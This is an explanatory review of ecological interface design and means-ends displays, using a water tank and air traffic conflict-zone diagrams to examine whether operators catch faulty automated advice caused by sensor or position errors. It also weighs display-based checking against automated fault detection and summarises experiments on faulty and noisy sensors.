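# Means-ends displays and the detection of errors in automated advice

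## Supervising automated advice, and what a means-ends display shows

A means-ends display is a screen for people who run a complex technical system, such as a power station or a sector of airspace. It shows the state of the system's parts and what each part is for. In a nuclear plant, for example, it shows that a pump moves water, that the water carries off heat, and that removing the heat keeps the reactor safe. The idea grew out of work on nuclear safety at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, where a research programme that began in the 1960s led Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues to ask how operators handle breakdowns that designers did not foresee. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) recounts how designers later applied the idea to medical devices, cockpits and air traffic control.

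In the early studies, the operator read the instruments and worked the valves. Increasingly, a computer recommends a specific action, such as having an air traffic controller turn one aircraft ten degrees to the left, and a human decides whether to approve it. These recommendations are called automated advice, and a single recommendation is called an advisory. Advocates of means-ends displays expect that operators who can trace an advisory back to the facts and purposes behind it will catch more of the wrong ones, and catch them sooner. Experiments support part of this expectation and contradict part of it.

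### The supervisor's task

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the human's role once a machine does the routine work. Most of the time, the human monitors a process in which nothing happens. She cites laboratory studies of vigilance which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where little happens. The knowledge the job requires also fades from lack of use. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to respond to an alarm has no time to do this.

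Judging the machine's decisions is harder still. A company installs the computer because it can decide faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. The person therefore cannot redo the calculation in the time available, and can only judge at what Bainbridge calls a "meta-level" whether the decision looks acceptable. Someone who doubts a decision needs to trace the steps that led to it and find where the disagreement starts. They can do this only if the computer works in a way and at a pace that a person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Checking also adds work. Bainbridge reports a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer aid, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

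The consequence of a slow check depends on what happens when the operator does nothing. Under *management by exception*, the machine carries out its advice unless the human vetoes it in time. In *Ecological Interface Design*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Bijsterbosch (2015) gave participants in a simulated air traffic task 30 seconds to accept or reject each advisory. The software would carry out any advisory left unanswered, even if the participant was still checking it.

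A hot-water tank illustrates the remaining terms. Suppose its thermometer reads 45 °C when the water is at 40 °C, so the machine recommends that the operator turn the heater down. *Detection* is noticing that something is wrong, even if the operator only senses that the reading does not fit. *Diagnosis* is identifying what is wrong and where, in this case that the thermometer reads five degrees high. Accepting and rejecting are the operator's responses to the advisory, and they are imperfect evidence of detection or diagnosis. An operator who rejects nearly every advisory will reject this one too, without having noticed a fault. Another may have diagnosed the fault and still accept the advisory to clear the message, then set the heater by hand.

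Diagnosis also matters more in some jobs than in others. Van Paassen and colleagues note that pilots typically respond to a mechanical failure by reconfiguring the aircraft if necessary, watching their resources and finding somewhere to land, and leave further diagnosis to the mechanics. Plant operators more often have to find the cause themselves.

### The abstraction hierarchy

A means-ends display takes its content from an *abstraction hierarchy*, a model that describes one work system in different terms at each level, from its purposes at the top to its physical parts at the bottom. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, give five levels that suit process plants. The right-hand column below applies them to a tank that holds 100 litres, takes in water at 10 °C through a valve, warms it with an electric element and supplies a kitchen.

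| Level | What it describes | The water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Give the kitchen enough water, at 40 °C |
| Abstract function | The flows of mass, energy, information or value behind that purpose | Water in, stored and out; heat in, stored and out |
| Generalized function | The basic jobs to do, whatever equipment does them | Adding, storing and removing water; heating it |
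| Physical function | The components, their settings and connections | Valve open to 2 litres a minute; element at 4.2 kilowatts |
| Physical form | What the components look like and where they are | A copper coil near the base; a valve on the left-hand pipe |

The tank is a simplified version of DURESS, a simulated plant with two reservoirs, two pumps, two heaters and six valves. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) worked through DURESS level by level in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*.

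Abstract function is the least familiar of them. For the tank, it consists of three equations. The first is the mass balance, dM/dt = F − D, where M is the mass of water stored, F the rate at which water enters and D the rate at which the kitchen draws it. The second is the heat balance, dE/dt = H + cFT₀ − cDT, where E is the stored heat counted from 0 °C, H the heater's output, c the heat capacity of water, T₀ the temperature of the incoming water and T the temperature of the water in the tank. The third gives the tank temperature, T = E/(cM).

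Holding the tank at 40 °C takes about 4.2 kilowatts when 2 litres a minute pass through it. If the operator opens the valve to 3 litres a minute to raise the level, the heat required rises to about 6.3 kilowatts. If the heater stays at 4.2 kilowatts, the tank starts to cool by roughly 0.3 °C a minute, so an action meant to meet the level goal upsets the temperature goal. No single gauge shows this conflict, because it depends on the relation between several readings.

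The connections between levels are *means-ends links*. If any item in the table is the "what", the level above is why it is there and the level below is how it gets done. Asking why therefore leads upward. For example, the copper coil near the base of the tank is there as the heating element. The element runs at 4.2 kilowatts to heat the water. The water needs heating because warm water carries more heat out than cold water brings in, so the balance needs another source of heat. The balance is kept so that the kitchen gets its water at 40 °C.

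Asking how also leads down from the other purpose, giving the kitchen enough water. The kitchen gets enough because inflow keeps pace with outflow, and inflow keeps pace because the system adds water as the kitchen draws it. The water comes through the feed valve, which is open to 2 litres a minute. This is the valve on the left-hand pipe.

Links need not be one to one. The valve serves both the water balance and the heat balance, since the water it lets in also cools the tank, so there are two reasons it is open so far. In their account of DURESS, Vicente and Rasmussen add that faults affect the levels above them in such a model, while the reasons for each level come from the levels above it. A leak, for example, disturbs the store of water, then both balances, and finally the supply and the temperature.

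There is modest evidence that people think in this way. Vicente and Rasmussen's 1992 paper lists studies of chess masters, programmers, repairers of electronic equipment and nuclear operators whose spoken reasoning fits levels of this kind, usually starting at a high level and moving down to the details. However, a scheme as broad as "purposes above, parts below" will fit a lot of human reasoning, and the fit does not show that a screen with the same layout improves anyone's judgement.

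"Goal structure" can mean the goals and constraints of the work, or the goals that the automation is pursuing. The hierarchy contains only the first, and Vicente and Rasmussen state that no controlling agent, human or machine, appears in it. Suppose the tank's controller also tries to keep the electricity bill down, and recommends letting the water fall to 35 °C until the evening tariff ends. A display of the work's goals would show that the advice gives up the 40 °C target, but not that it is meant to save money. A display of the machine's goals would show the reason for the advice. It could also make bad advice look sensible, since a controller with a faulty thermometer may be pursuing the right goal based on a wrong temperature reading.

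### Ecological interface design

*Ecological interface design* is a method for showing the constraints and means-ends links of the work on the display. The word "ecological" goes back to the psychologist James Gibson, who held that the scene in front of a moving animal already contains the information it needs to steer. Control rooms had no equivalent because, according to van Paassen and colleagues, the data were usually there but not arranged to make relations such as the mass and energy balances stand out.

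The designer draws the relations on the display. For DURESS, Vicente and Rasmussen drew the water balance as a funnel whose width shows the inflow at the top and the outflow at the bottom. When the bottom is wider, anyone can see that the level will fall. The ordinary diagram of the same plant showed the purposes, the settings and the layout, but left out the two levels between the purposes and the settings. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Flach, Vicente and colleagues (1999) divide the designer's problem into two parts: matching the features of the display to the constraints of the work, and making the whole display visually coherent.

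Vicente and Rasmussen start from the work because the list of tasks or likely faults that most designers start from cannot, by definition, cover events that nobody anticipated. They cite a review of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents, in which the errors that led to accidents arose in unfamiliar situations that designers had not or could not have foreseen. A working plant satisfies all its constraints, and a fault breaks at least one. An operator can see the break only if the display shows every variable in the broken constraint. Nobody knows beforehand which constraint will break, so the display has to show the variables in all of them.

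The other half of the method concerns the operator, and rests on Rasmussen's distinction between three kinds of behaviour:

- *Skill-based* behaviour is practised movement that runs off without thought, such as turning a tap to the right warmth.
- *Rule-based* behaviour is a stored response to a familiar cue: the low-level light comes on, and the operator opens the feed valve.
- *Knowledge-based* behaviour is reasoning from an understanding of how the system works.

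Skills and rules draw on perception, which is fast and takes little effort. Reasoning is slow, goes one step at a time and strains memory, but only reasoning can deal with something new. Vicente and Rasmussen illustrate the difference with an experiment by Egon Brunswik, in which people judged size either by eye or by arithmetic. The people using arithmetic gave more answers that were exactly right, but their answers were spread more than ten times as widely as those judged by eye.

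A rule fails when its cue no longer indicates what it usually does. Operators at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, used the water level in one vessel, the pressurizer, to judge how much water the whole cooling system held. The rule usually worked, but during the plant's 1979 accident steam formed in the system, and operators who followed the rule concluded that the pressurizer held a great deal of water when it was mostly full of steam.

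Ecological interface design therefore aims to spare operators from reasoning when a glance is enough, and to support all three kinds of behaviour, because real work mixes them. Vicente and Rasmussen give one principle for each. For skills, operators should be able to act directly on the objects they see on the screen. For rules, each constraint should have one consistent visual cue, so that the cue keeps its meaning, unlike the pressurizer level. For knowledge, the display should show the whole abstraction hierarchy, so that operators have an external model to reason with.

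### Implicit links, explicit links and two predictions

A display can show every level but leave the viewer to work out the links between them. The operator must infer an *implicit link* from shape or position on the screen, whereas the interface draws or highlights an *explicit link*. On a screen for the water tank, placing a bar for heat input next to a picture of the element leaves the link implicit. If the bar lights up when the operator touches the element, the link is explicit. The DURESS display drew one of its links as a line. The line ran across from the level of stored heat, met a diagonal whose slope depended on the volume of water, and dropped to the temperature scale. This represented the equation T = E/(cM) graphically.

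Bijsterbosch compared the two kinds of link on a solution space diagram, an air traffic display that marks the headings and speeds at which an aircraft would come into conflict with others. Every participant could in principle work out which aircraft had caused a marked area from the area's position and width. Half of them could also point at an aircraft to highlight its area, a step up the hierarchy, or click on an area to highlight the aircraft that caused it, a step down.

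Explicit links should help controllers detect errors, because a mismatch between an advisory and the facts beneath it should be easier to find when those facts are a click away. Bijsterbosch argued that the highlighting would spare controllers from working out these relations in their heads and leave them more capacity to judge the advice. Controllers should also respond faster, because the interface does part of the search.

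Explicit links may help operators detect errors without making them respond faster. Response time is roughly the number of checks an operator makes multiplied by the time each one takes, plus the time to decide. An explicit link shortens each check, but it may also lead operators to make more checks, because those that were once too laborious are now worth making. If a check drops from six seconds to three, but the operator goes from two checks to five, total checking time rises from 12 seconds to 15, and the extra checks may make the operator more likely to notice a fault. Bijsterbosch interpreted the longer response times in the Delft experiment as a sign that people were using the links to check. Links could also speed up responses without improving detection, since an operator who finds the highlighting reassuring may accept the advice at once and miss the error.

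The distinction between skills, rules and knowledge is another reason to expect operators to take longer over advice they doubt than over advice they accept. They can accept advice at a glance if it looks familiar and fits what the display shows. Doubt leads them into knowledge-based reasoning, which takes time even with a good display. A slower answer therefore does not prove that a display has failed, but under management by exception a correct veto has no effect if it arrives after the deadline.

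## The case for the display: how a visible link can expose faulty advice

The designers' argument begins with a fault in a physical part low in the system, such as the thermometer that reads 45 °C when the tank is at 40 °C. The machine advises the operator to turn the heater down, and keeps advising less heat until the thermometer reads 40 °C. If the operator follows this advice, the kitchen ends up with water at 35 °C, so the fault has spread upward and defeated the purpose of the system.

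An operator who sees only the temperature and the recommendation has no reason to object, because turning the heater down is the right response to a tank at 45 °C. The heat balance provides a reason. With 2 litres a minute passing through, holding the water at 45 °C would take about 4.9 kilowatts, but the element is supplying 4.2. If the thermometer were right, the tank would be cooling by about 0.1 °C a minute, but the reading stays at 45 °C. The operator can conclude that the thermometer, the flow meter or the power meter is wrong, even before working out which.

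The operator did not need a list of the ways thermometers fail, because scale on the probe, a loose wire, a calibration mistake or a cause nobody had thought of would all upset the balance in the same way. Vicente and Rasmussen compare this search for broken constraints to a program by Randall Davis that troubleshoots digital circuits. The program works out what values a working circuit would produce and looks for mismatches, so it can diagnose faults that nobody entered into it.

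Control engineers use the same principle when they run a mathematical model beside a plant and treat any unexpected difference between the two as a sign of a fault. They leave the comparison to a computer, whereas ecological interface design leaves it to the operator. Bijsterbosch gives the usual reason, that a model may be inadequate for events its builders did not anticipate. The display weakens this argument, because it too draws its constraints from the designers' model, and any relation missing from the model will be missing from the screen. The operator's advantage is knowledge from outside the model, such as having seen a plumber working on the probe that morning.

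The levels of the hierarchy should also shorten the search for the cause. In Vicente and Rasmussen's example of a broken television, a repairer who first finds that the power supply has failed can ignore every component that does not serve it. A parts list arranged by location would not allow this, since neighbouring parts may serve different functions. The display can therefore make a fault visible, but Vicente and Rasmussen add that operators may still overlook or misread the information.

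### Building a conflict zone

A designer can take the important relations for a tank from a physics textbook. Mulder, Borst and van Paassen (2017), in *Designing for Situation Awareness*, describe how much harder this was for aircraft. The equations of flight describe the motion of one aircraft well, but they are little help in keeping two apart. The Delft group ran many computer simulations of approaching aircraft before settling on relative motion and separation as the middle of the hierarchy. The purposes of safe, productive and efficient flight are above these, and the manoeuvres, the aircraft and their positions are below.

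The solution space diagram draws this middle level. Suppose a controller is responsible for aircraft A, which is flying north at 420 knots. Aircraft B is 30 nautical miles away to the north-east, at the same altitude, flying west at the same speed. (All miles here are nautical.) B's conflict zone takes four steps to build:

1. Subtract B's velocity from A's. The result is A's velocity as seen from B, which here is 594 knots to the north-east, straight at B. The two aircraft would meet in about three minutes.
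2. Draw a circle around B with a radius R of 5 miles, the minimum separation. A will come too close if its relative velocity points into the circle.
3. Draw the two lines from A that just touch the circle. Each makes an angle of arcsin(R/d) with the line from A to B, where d is the distance between them. At 30 miles this half-angle is 9.6 degrees. Any relative velocity between the two lines leads to a loss of separation, whatever its size.
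4. Add B's velocity to every velocity in the wedge. Controllers give instructions in actual headings and speeds, so the wedge has to be in those terms too. The addition slides the whole wedge across the diagram without turning it, until its tip sits at the end of the arrow that represents B's velocity.

The wedge is now B's conflict zone. If the tip of A's velocity arrow lies inside it, A and B are in conflict. Two circles around A mark its lowest and highest speeds. Any point between the circles and outside every zone is a safe combination of heading and speed as long as the other aircraft hold their course.

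In the example, A's arrow lies on the centre line of the zone. Because the aircraft fly at equal speeds, the zone covers headings up to 19 degrees on either side of north. A 20-degree right turn would take A behind B with just over 5 miles to spare, and a 20-degree left turn would take it ahead of B by the same margin.

Earlier separation displays in the cockpit made advice harder to check. They showed one band of forbidden headings for the current speed and another of forbidden speeds for the current heading. The most efficient way out of a conflict often combines small changes of heading and speed. As Mulder and colleagues point out, such a solution often fell inside both bands, so good advice looked wrong and pilots lost confidence in it. The conflict zone combines the bands for every speed and heading, so a combined solution appears clearly as a point just outside it.

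The zones also show whether solving one conflict would create another. Mulder and colleagues cite an analysis in which close to half of all short-term conflict alerts in air traffic control came from controllers' responses to earlier alerts. They expect the diagram to minimize that share, but this effect has not been measured. Controllers can also use the diagram to check a machine's advice, since the constraints of traffic apply to any solution. Mulder and colleagues therefore call the display a "transparent window to the automation".

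### How a position error opens a false gap

In Bijsterbosch's simulated control room, radar supplied the positions of the aircraft symbols on the screen. The conflict zones came from Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), a system in which each aircraft transmits the position and velocity measured by its own navigation equipment. If an aircraft broadcasts a wrong position, its symbol stays in the right place but its zone moves, so the two no longer match.

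Suppose B's broadcast position lags 7.5 miles behind its true position, about a minute of flight at 420 knots. B is flying west, so the broadcast places it too far east. From A, B appears 35.7 miles away instead of 30, and 8.5 degrees farther to the right. The zone turns by the same angle and becomes slightly narrower.

| A's heading at 420 knots | On the diagram | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| 341° to 001° | Safe | Conflict with B |
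| 001° to 019° | Conflict with B | Conflict with B |
| 019° to 033° | Conflict with B | Safe |

The top row is a 20-degree gap that looks safe but includes due north, the heading on which A and B collide.

The error then passes into the advice. Suppose A starts on a heading of 010°, where the diagram correctly shows a conflict because A would pass about 2.6 miles from B. A program looking for the smallest turn out of the zone, in steps of ten degrees, would recommend turning ten degrees left, to due north. A would then collide with B, even though the program calculated correctly from its data.

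Bijsterbosch built his faulty advisories on the same pattern. In a typical case, one aircraft had to avoid two others, and the correct advice was to pass behind both. When the broadcast position of one of those two lagged by 7.5 miles, white space appeared between their zones, and the advisory pointed into it. He had to choose traffic that would keep the false gap open for the full 30 seconds the controller had to answer.

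A controller who checks only whether the recommended arrow points into white space will approve such an advisory, because the advisory and the diagram are both based on the same wrong position. However, B's zone does not match B's symbol. Its centre line should run parallel to the line from A to B on the radar screen, but it is off by 8.5 degrees.

### How large an error the eye can catch

The turn of the zone depends on the size of the position error, its direction and the distance between the aircraft. Call the error e, and let p be the angle between the error and the line of sight from A to B. The broadcast then places B at a distance d + e cos p along the line of sight and e sin p to one side of it, so the zone turns by

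atan2(e sin p, d + e cos p)

where atan2 gives the angle whose tangent is the first quantity divided by the second. The table shows the turn when the error is at right angles to the line of sight, first for an error of 7.5 miles and then for one of half a mile.

| Distance between aircraft | Half-angle of the true zone | Turn, 7.5-mile error | Turn, half-mile error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 miles | 19.5° | 26.6° | 1.9° |
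| 30 miles | 9.6° | 14.0° | 1.0° |
| 50 miles | 5.7° | 8.5° | 0.6° |

With the larger error, the turn exceeds the half-angle at every distance, so the true collision course always falls outside the displayed zone. This happens whenever the sideways part of the error, e sin p, is greater than R (5 miles), as long as the aircraft are further apart than the size of the error. An error that hides a collision course at 15 miles therefore also hides one at 50, but at 50 miles it turns the zone by only a third as much and is much harder to see.

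Bijsterbosch judged that these changes become difficult to see on a radar screen beyond about 50 miles. He assumed a 10-mile error, so the limit may be shorter for the 7.5-mile error he used in the experiment. In a preliminary trial, errors at long range were practically impossible to notice by eye. He therefore timed the advisories for well-developed conflicts, with less than a minute left before loss of separation. Mulder and colleagues give three to five minutes as the usual horizon for systems that help pilots keep apart, so in many real conflicts the advice would arrive well before the evidence against it was easy to see.

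The direction of the error also matters. If B is flying straight towards A and its broadcast lags, the error lies along the line of sight, so the zone narrows but does not turn. At a distance of 30 miles, its half-angle is 7.7 degrees instead of 9.6. To notice this, a controller would have to know how wide the zone should be at that distance, which is much harder than seeing that it points the wrong way.

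Errors of 7.5 miles are also rarer than Bijsterbosch's description of them as "frequently occurring" suggests. One survey he summarises, from the London area, reported typical errors ranging from 31 metres to 14.3 kilometres, or 7.7 miles. The others found much smaller errors: 254 metres in southern Europe, 33 to 300 metres on a route in China, and under 926 metres (half a mile) for 95 per cent of reports at ground stations around Europe. A half-mile error turns the zone by about a degree at 30 miles. Nobody would see the change, but it would reduce a 5-mile separation by at most about half a mile.

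Medium-sized errors are awkward because they are large enough to matter, yet a busy controller could easily miss them. At a distance of 30 miles, a 3-mile position error at right angles to the line of sight rotates the zone by 5.7 degrees. An advisory that sends A along the edge of the rotated zone will take it within 2 miles of B instead of 5.

### Following the links in both directions

Even without highlighting, a trained controller can read an aircraft's bearing from the direction of its conflict zone, its speed and heading from the position of the tip, and its distance from the width. The rate at which the zone widens shows how quickly the two aircraft are closing. In principle, the controller can compare each of these implicit links with the radar picture.

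The comparison is awkward in practice. Step 4 of the construction slides the zone away from the line of sight, so the zone does not point exactly at its aircraft. The controller has to know which aircraft the zone belongs to, then judge whether two separate lines are parallel.

Crowded traffic makes the second part much harder. The zone of an aircraft 15 miles away is more than three times as wide as that of an aircraft 50 miles away, and when the two line up, the wider zone can completely hide the narrower one. A zone that has turned away from its own aircraft may also point towards another. With nine other aircraft at random bearings, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one lies within 10 degrees of the false bearing. The controller could then mistake the displaced zone for that aircraft's and see nothing wrong.

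Bijsterbosch's explicit links remove the guesswork about which zone belongs to which aircraft. Hovering over an aircraft highlights its zone (*bottom-up linking*), and clicking on a zone highlights its aircraft (*top-down linking*). Where several zones overlap, a click highlights every aircraft that rules out the heading and speed at that point.

The highlighting pairs each aircraft with its own zone even when the positions disagree. Once the controller knows that a zone belongs to B, they can tell that it is wrong if it points 8.5 degrees away from B, because it can't belong to a neighbouring aircraft. This is why Bijsterbosch expected the links to matter most in complex traffic, since a controller can match zones to symbols by eye when only two or three aircraft are on the screen.

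The quickest way to check an advisory that points into a false gap would be to use the link in both directions, from zone to aircraft and back. Clicking in the gap reveals nothing because no zone covers it, but the controller can click on the zones on either side. In the example, clicking on the zone just to the right of due north would light up B. The controller would then see that B is on a bearing of 45 degrees while its zone runs along a bearing of about 53 degrees. Moving the cursor over B would confirm the match, which is useful if several zones overlap where the controller clicked. Starting from the aircraft would mean trying one symbol after another, although participants in the experiment hovered far more often than they clicked.

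The computer could do the comparison instead. The software in this control room had both positions for every aircraft, so it could have measured the distance between them and raised an alarm whenever that distance exceeded, say, one mile. This would have caught the 3-mile error as easily as the 7.5-mile one, at any range and in any amount of traffic. Bijsterbosch acknowledges that the diagram had no such aid. For faults that designers can foresee, the alarm looks like the better tool. The argument for the visible link is strongest for faults that nobody wrote an alarm for. The experiment did not test that case, because the experimenters chose the fault in advance and told participants that position errors could occur.

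### Faults that break no visible relation

Some faults are too small to stand out. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that sensors are noisy and models inexact, so the readings always stray a little from the constraints, even in a plant with no faults. In the tank, a flow meter accurate to 5 per cent makes the heat balance uncertain by about 0.2 kilowatts. The faulty thermometer leaves a shortfall of 0.7 kilowatts, well above that uncertainty. A thermometer reading one degree high would leave a shortfall of only 0.14 kilowatts, and the operator would have no reason to suspect it.

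Other faults involve constraints that the screen does not show. Mulder and colleagues note that cockpit automation typically accounts for only part of the situation, such as the traffic but not the terrain. A diagram that shows only traffic has the same limitation, so an advisory to fly towards a mountain would point into white space. Each conflict zone also assumes that the other aircraft will hold its present velocity. If B is due to turn in two minutes, an advisory that ignores the turn may be wrong even though every symbol and zone is correct.

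The argument also fails when the readings on both sides of a relation share the same error. Suppose the thermometers in the tank and the inlet pipe both read five degrees high, showing 45 °C and 15 °C instead of 40 °C and 10 °C. With inflow and outflow equal, the heat balance depends only on the difference between the two temperatures, which is still 30 degrees, so the heater's 4.2 kilowatts matches what the balance requires. The machine still recommends turning the heater down, but now the balance gives the operator no reason to reject the advice.

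A missing instrument can have the same effect. If the tank has no power meter, the designer may have the display calculate the heater's output from the temperatures and the flow. With one faulty thermometer, the calculated output will be 4.9 kilowatts, exactly what a tank at 45 °C would need. The energy balance will hold only because the software calculated the output to fit it. An experiment on a simulated pasteurising plant is consistent with this. *Minimal Instrumentation May Compromise Failure Diagnosis with an Ecological Interface* (Reising and Sanderson, 2004) compared an ecological display with a conventional plant diagram. With a full set of instruments, the ecological display gave the best diagnosis on average, and its performance suffered only when the instruments were kept to a minimum.

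In air traffic control, the radar provides the independent check. If the radar failed and the aircraft symbols also had to come from the broadcasts, B's symbol would move back 7.5 miles together with its zone. The zone would again run parallel to the line between the two symbols, and hovering over B would highlight a zone where the controller expected it. The advice to turn ten degrees left, onto a collision course, would pass every check the controller could make on the screen.

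## The case against: a display built on bad data can still look right

Sceptics of ecological displays worry that advice could pass every check on the screen and still cause two aircraft to collide. They expect operators to trust a clear, coherent picture even when the data behind it are wrong. They also argue that if comparing two readings exposes a fault, a computer can make the comparison more reliably than a person.

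### Taking the displayed state for the real one

In his review of the objections, Bijsterbosch describes the concern about trust, which is that a display that makes the constraints of the work easy to see also makes it easy to mistake the displayed state of the system for the actual one. Someone who reads a row of dials and does the sums knows that the answer depends on the dials, whereas someone who looks at a funnel on a screen just sees a tank filling up.

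The funnel depends on meters too. In the DURESS display, Vicente and Rasmussen made the slope of its side proportional to the inflow reading minus the outflow reading. Suppose the kitchen tank has the same display, and its inflow meter sticks at zero while water still flows in and out at 2 litres a minute. The funnel closes at the top, and the tank appears to the operator to be 50 minutes from empty. The feed valve is open, but no water seems to be passing through it.

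Vicente and Rasmussen use this pattern to illustrate how their display makes a blockage easy to diagnose. But a dead flow meter produces the same pattern. If the meter has failed, an operator who diagnoses a blockage and opens a second feed line will overfill the tank.

The same screen shows evidence against a blockage. A blockage would have lowered the level from 100 litres to 90 after five minutes, but the level hasn't moved. To notice this, the operator has to remember the earlier level and doubt a figure that plainly shows the water running out. If the software calculates one reading from another, as in the tank with no power meter, the screen may not show even that evidence.

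Vicente and Rasmussen, who founded the method, knew about the problem. Bijsterbosch traces the doubts about incorrect sensor data back to their 1992 paper, and in 1990 they had already borrowed a warning from Gibson. A person looking at an ordinary scene can explore it further to test what they see. Gibson wrote that this "reality testing" is missing when people see through an instrument, because someone else has already chosen what they will see. Vicente and Rasmussen concluded that with ecological displays, "You have to trust the designer."

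Vicente and Rasmussen illustrate the risk with a thought experiment about tying a shoe. The operator types commands to two robot arms while reading 15 dials, which give the position in three dimensions of each lace, each arm and the shoe. If a lace snaps, its tension would help diagnose the fault, but no dial shows it because the designer did not think it mattered. The dials caricature conventional control rooms, but Vicente and Rasmussen accept that an ecological display also conveys a fixed set of properties, and that a fault may make a property outside that set important.

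They answer that mass and energy are always conserved, so a display based on the conservation laws gives operators something to rely on in any emergency. The water and heat do obey those laws, but the readings on the screen may not.

Vicente and Rasmussen also hold that designers should check the content of a display by analysis, and use experiments only to decide its form. A sceptic could fairly object that if the designer's analysis leaves something out, an experimenter who takes the test faults from the same analysis is unlikely to find the omission.

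Trust in familiar instruments is a problem with ordinary displays too. Youmans and Ohlsson (2005) studied what happens when an instrument fails and a backup is available. They state their conclusion in their title, *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*. If practice makes people slow to turn to a second source, operators would need practice with failed instruments as well as a second source on the screen.

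### Leaving fault diagnosis to the computer

According to Bijsterbosch, control theorists want fault diagnosis to be completely automated, because they fear that people will overlook faulty sensors. He lists three families of methods:

- *Parity equations* combine readings that should balance. Whatever is left over is the *residual*, which should stay close to zero.
- *State estimation* uses a model to predict the next readings from earlier ones, and compares the prediction with what the sensors report.
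- *Parameter estimation* repeatedly works out a property of the system, such as how fast it loses heat, and treats an unexpected change as a sign of a fault.

For air traffic, the simplest check is the alarm on the gap between an aircraft's radar and broadcast positions. Its threshold has to allow for ordinary measurement error. Suppose that the two positions of a healthy aircraft differ by random amounts in the north–south and east–west directions, each with a standard deviation σ of 0.25 miles. The chance that the gap exceeds a threshold t at any one update is

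exp(−t²/2σ²)

With a threshold of 1 mile, about 1 in 3,000 comparisons gives a false alarm. Twenty aircraft with an update every five seconds produce 14,400 comparisons an hour, and so about five false alarms. Controllers would soon stop paying attention to them. Raising the threshold to 1.5 miles cuts the rate to about one false alarm every 4,600 hours.

A 7.5-mile gap is five times the higher threshold, so the computer would raise the alarm at the first update after the gap appeared. The alarm shows only that the two positions disagree, but the computer can often identify the cause. At 420 knots, an aircraft flies 7.5 miles in 64 seconds. If the broadcast position matches the radar position from 64 seconds earlier, the likely cause is a delayed message. The software could then redraw the zone from the current radar position and withdraw the advisory before the controller had looked at it.

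Parity equations can also separate faults that look alike to a person. The table applies them to the water tank, with water flowing through at 2 litres a minute and the heater at 4.2 kilowatts. Each residual is the change the sensors record minus the change the balance predicts from the other readings.

| Fault | Residual in the water balance | Residual in the heat balance |
|---|---|---|
| Tank thermometer reads 5 °C high | 0 | +0.70 kW |
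| Power meter reads 0.70 kW low | 0 | +0.70 kW |
| Inflow meter reads 0.5 litres a minute high | −0.5 litres a minute | −0.35 kW |
| Leak of 0.5 litres a minute | −0.5 litres a minute | −1.40 kW |

A leak and a faulty inflow meter disturb the water balance equally. They differ in the heat balance because leaking water leaves at 40 °C, while the extra water that the meter reports would have entered at 10 °C. The heat residual for the leak is therefore four times as large. A computer can easily calculate that ratio, whereas an operator would have to judge it from the shape of two graphics. Neither can tell the thermometer fault from the power meter fault without another sensor.

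Defenders of ecological displays reply that such checks cover only the faults somebody anticipated. Suppose the insulation comes off and the tank loses an extra 0.70 kilowatts to the room. The water residual is zero and the heat residual is −0.70 kilowatts, the same pattern that a thermometer reading 5 °C low would produce. If the programmer listed the thermometer fault but not the lost insulation, the software would wrongly correct a reading of 40 °C to 45 °C, and might turn the heater down on a tank that was already cooling. A person who saw the insulation on the floor would know that the tank was losing extra heat.

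The software detected this fault but misdiagnosed it. A conservation check can detect any large enough disturbance, whether or not its cause is listed. The defenders' reply is therefore stronger for diagnosis than for detection. The reply also applies to comparisons that nobody thought to program, such as one between radar and broadcast positions in a system whose designers assumed both were right.

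People also don't notice problems the way a threshold alarm does. In *Problem detection*, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004) reviewed incidents from a variety of natural settings. The incidents did not fit an earlier account in which discrepancies accumulate until they reach a threshold and the person becomes concerned, partly because the cues to a problem can be subtle and depend on the context. A one-mile position error may not matter for an aircraft alone in its part of the sky, but it matters a great deal for one about to pass close to another. An experienced controller can take this into account, but subtle cues are easy to miss.

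The two approaches can be combined. Bijsterbosch suggests building the analytical tools into the interface and leaving the decision to the operator. The radar screen could, for example, show the position gap beside each aircraft and mark any gap above 1.5 miles. The computer would make the comparison, which it does well, and the controller would decide whether to act.

### Experiments with faulty and noisy sensors

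Bijsterbosch reads the process-control literature as showing that, when sensors fail, operators do at least as well with ecological displays as with ordinary ones. They should do worse if they mistake what the display shows for the actual state of the plant. The studies usually cited for this reading include a comparison by Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente, and two others with more specific lessons.

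In Reising and Sanderson's experiment on a simulated pasteurising plant, the ecological display was best only with a full set of instruments. When the instruments were minimally adequate, performance fell with both displays, but much further with the ecological one. Performance with the ecological display was then slightly worse than with the conventional plant diagram, although that difference was not statistically significant.

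In the tank, one equation relates the inflow, the outflow and the rate at which the volume changes. Sensors for any two of these are minimally adequate, because the software can calculate the third and draw a complete funnel. But with only two sensors, the funnel will agree with the rest of the display whatever the sensors read. A third sensor adds nothing to the picture when everything works, but it provides the only check on the other two. In general, the number of independent checks is the number of sensors minus the number needed to determine the state of the system.

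This also suggests why the ecological display lost more. On a plant diagram, a faulty inflow meter affects one number. On an ecological display with few sensors, the same meter may feed the funnel, the calculated volume, the slope of the diagonal and the stored heat. One bad reading would distort several graphics consistently, and an operator could mistake their agreement for confirmation. Reising and Sanderson's result fits this explanation but does not establish it.

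The sceptics' worry therefore seems justified when instruments are sparse, though the result is better described as a lost advantage than as clear harm. Sparse instrumentation matters in practice because companies do not usually install sensors just to confirm values they can calculate from other sensors. Reising (1999), in *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, had already suggested that ordinary instrumentation practice might undermine ecological displays.

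The second study, *Ecological interface design and sensor noise* (St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente, 2013), gradually increased the random error in selected sensors of DURESS III, a later version of the simulated plant. Participants with the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster at every level of noise. They also kept the plant steadier, with fewer and shorter swings around the targets.

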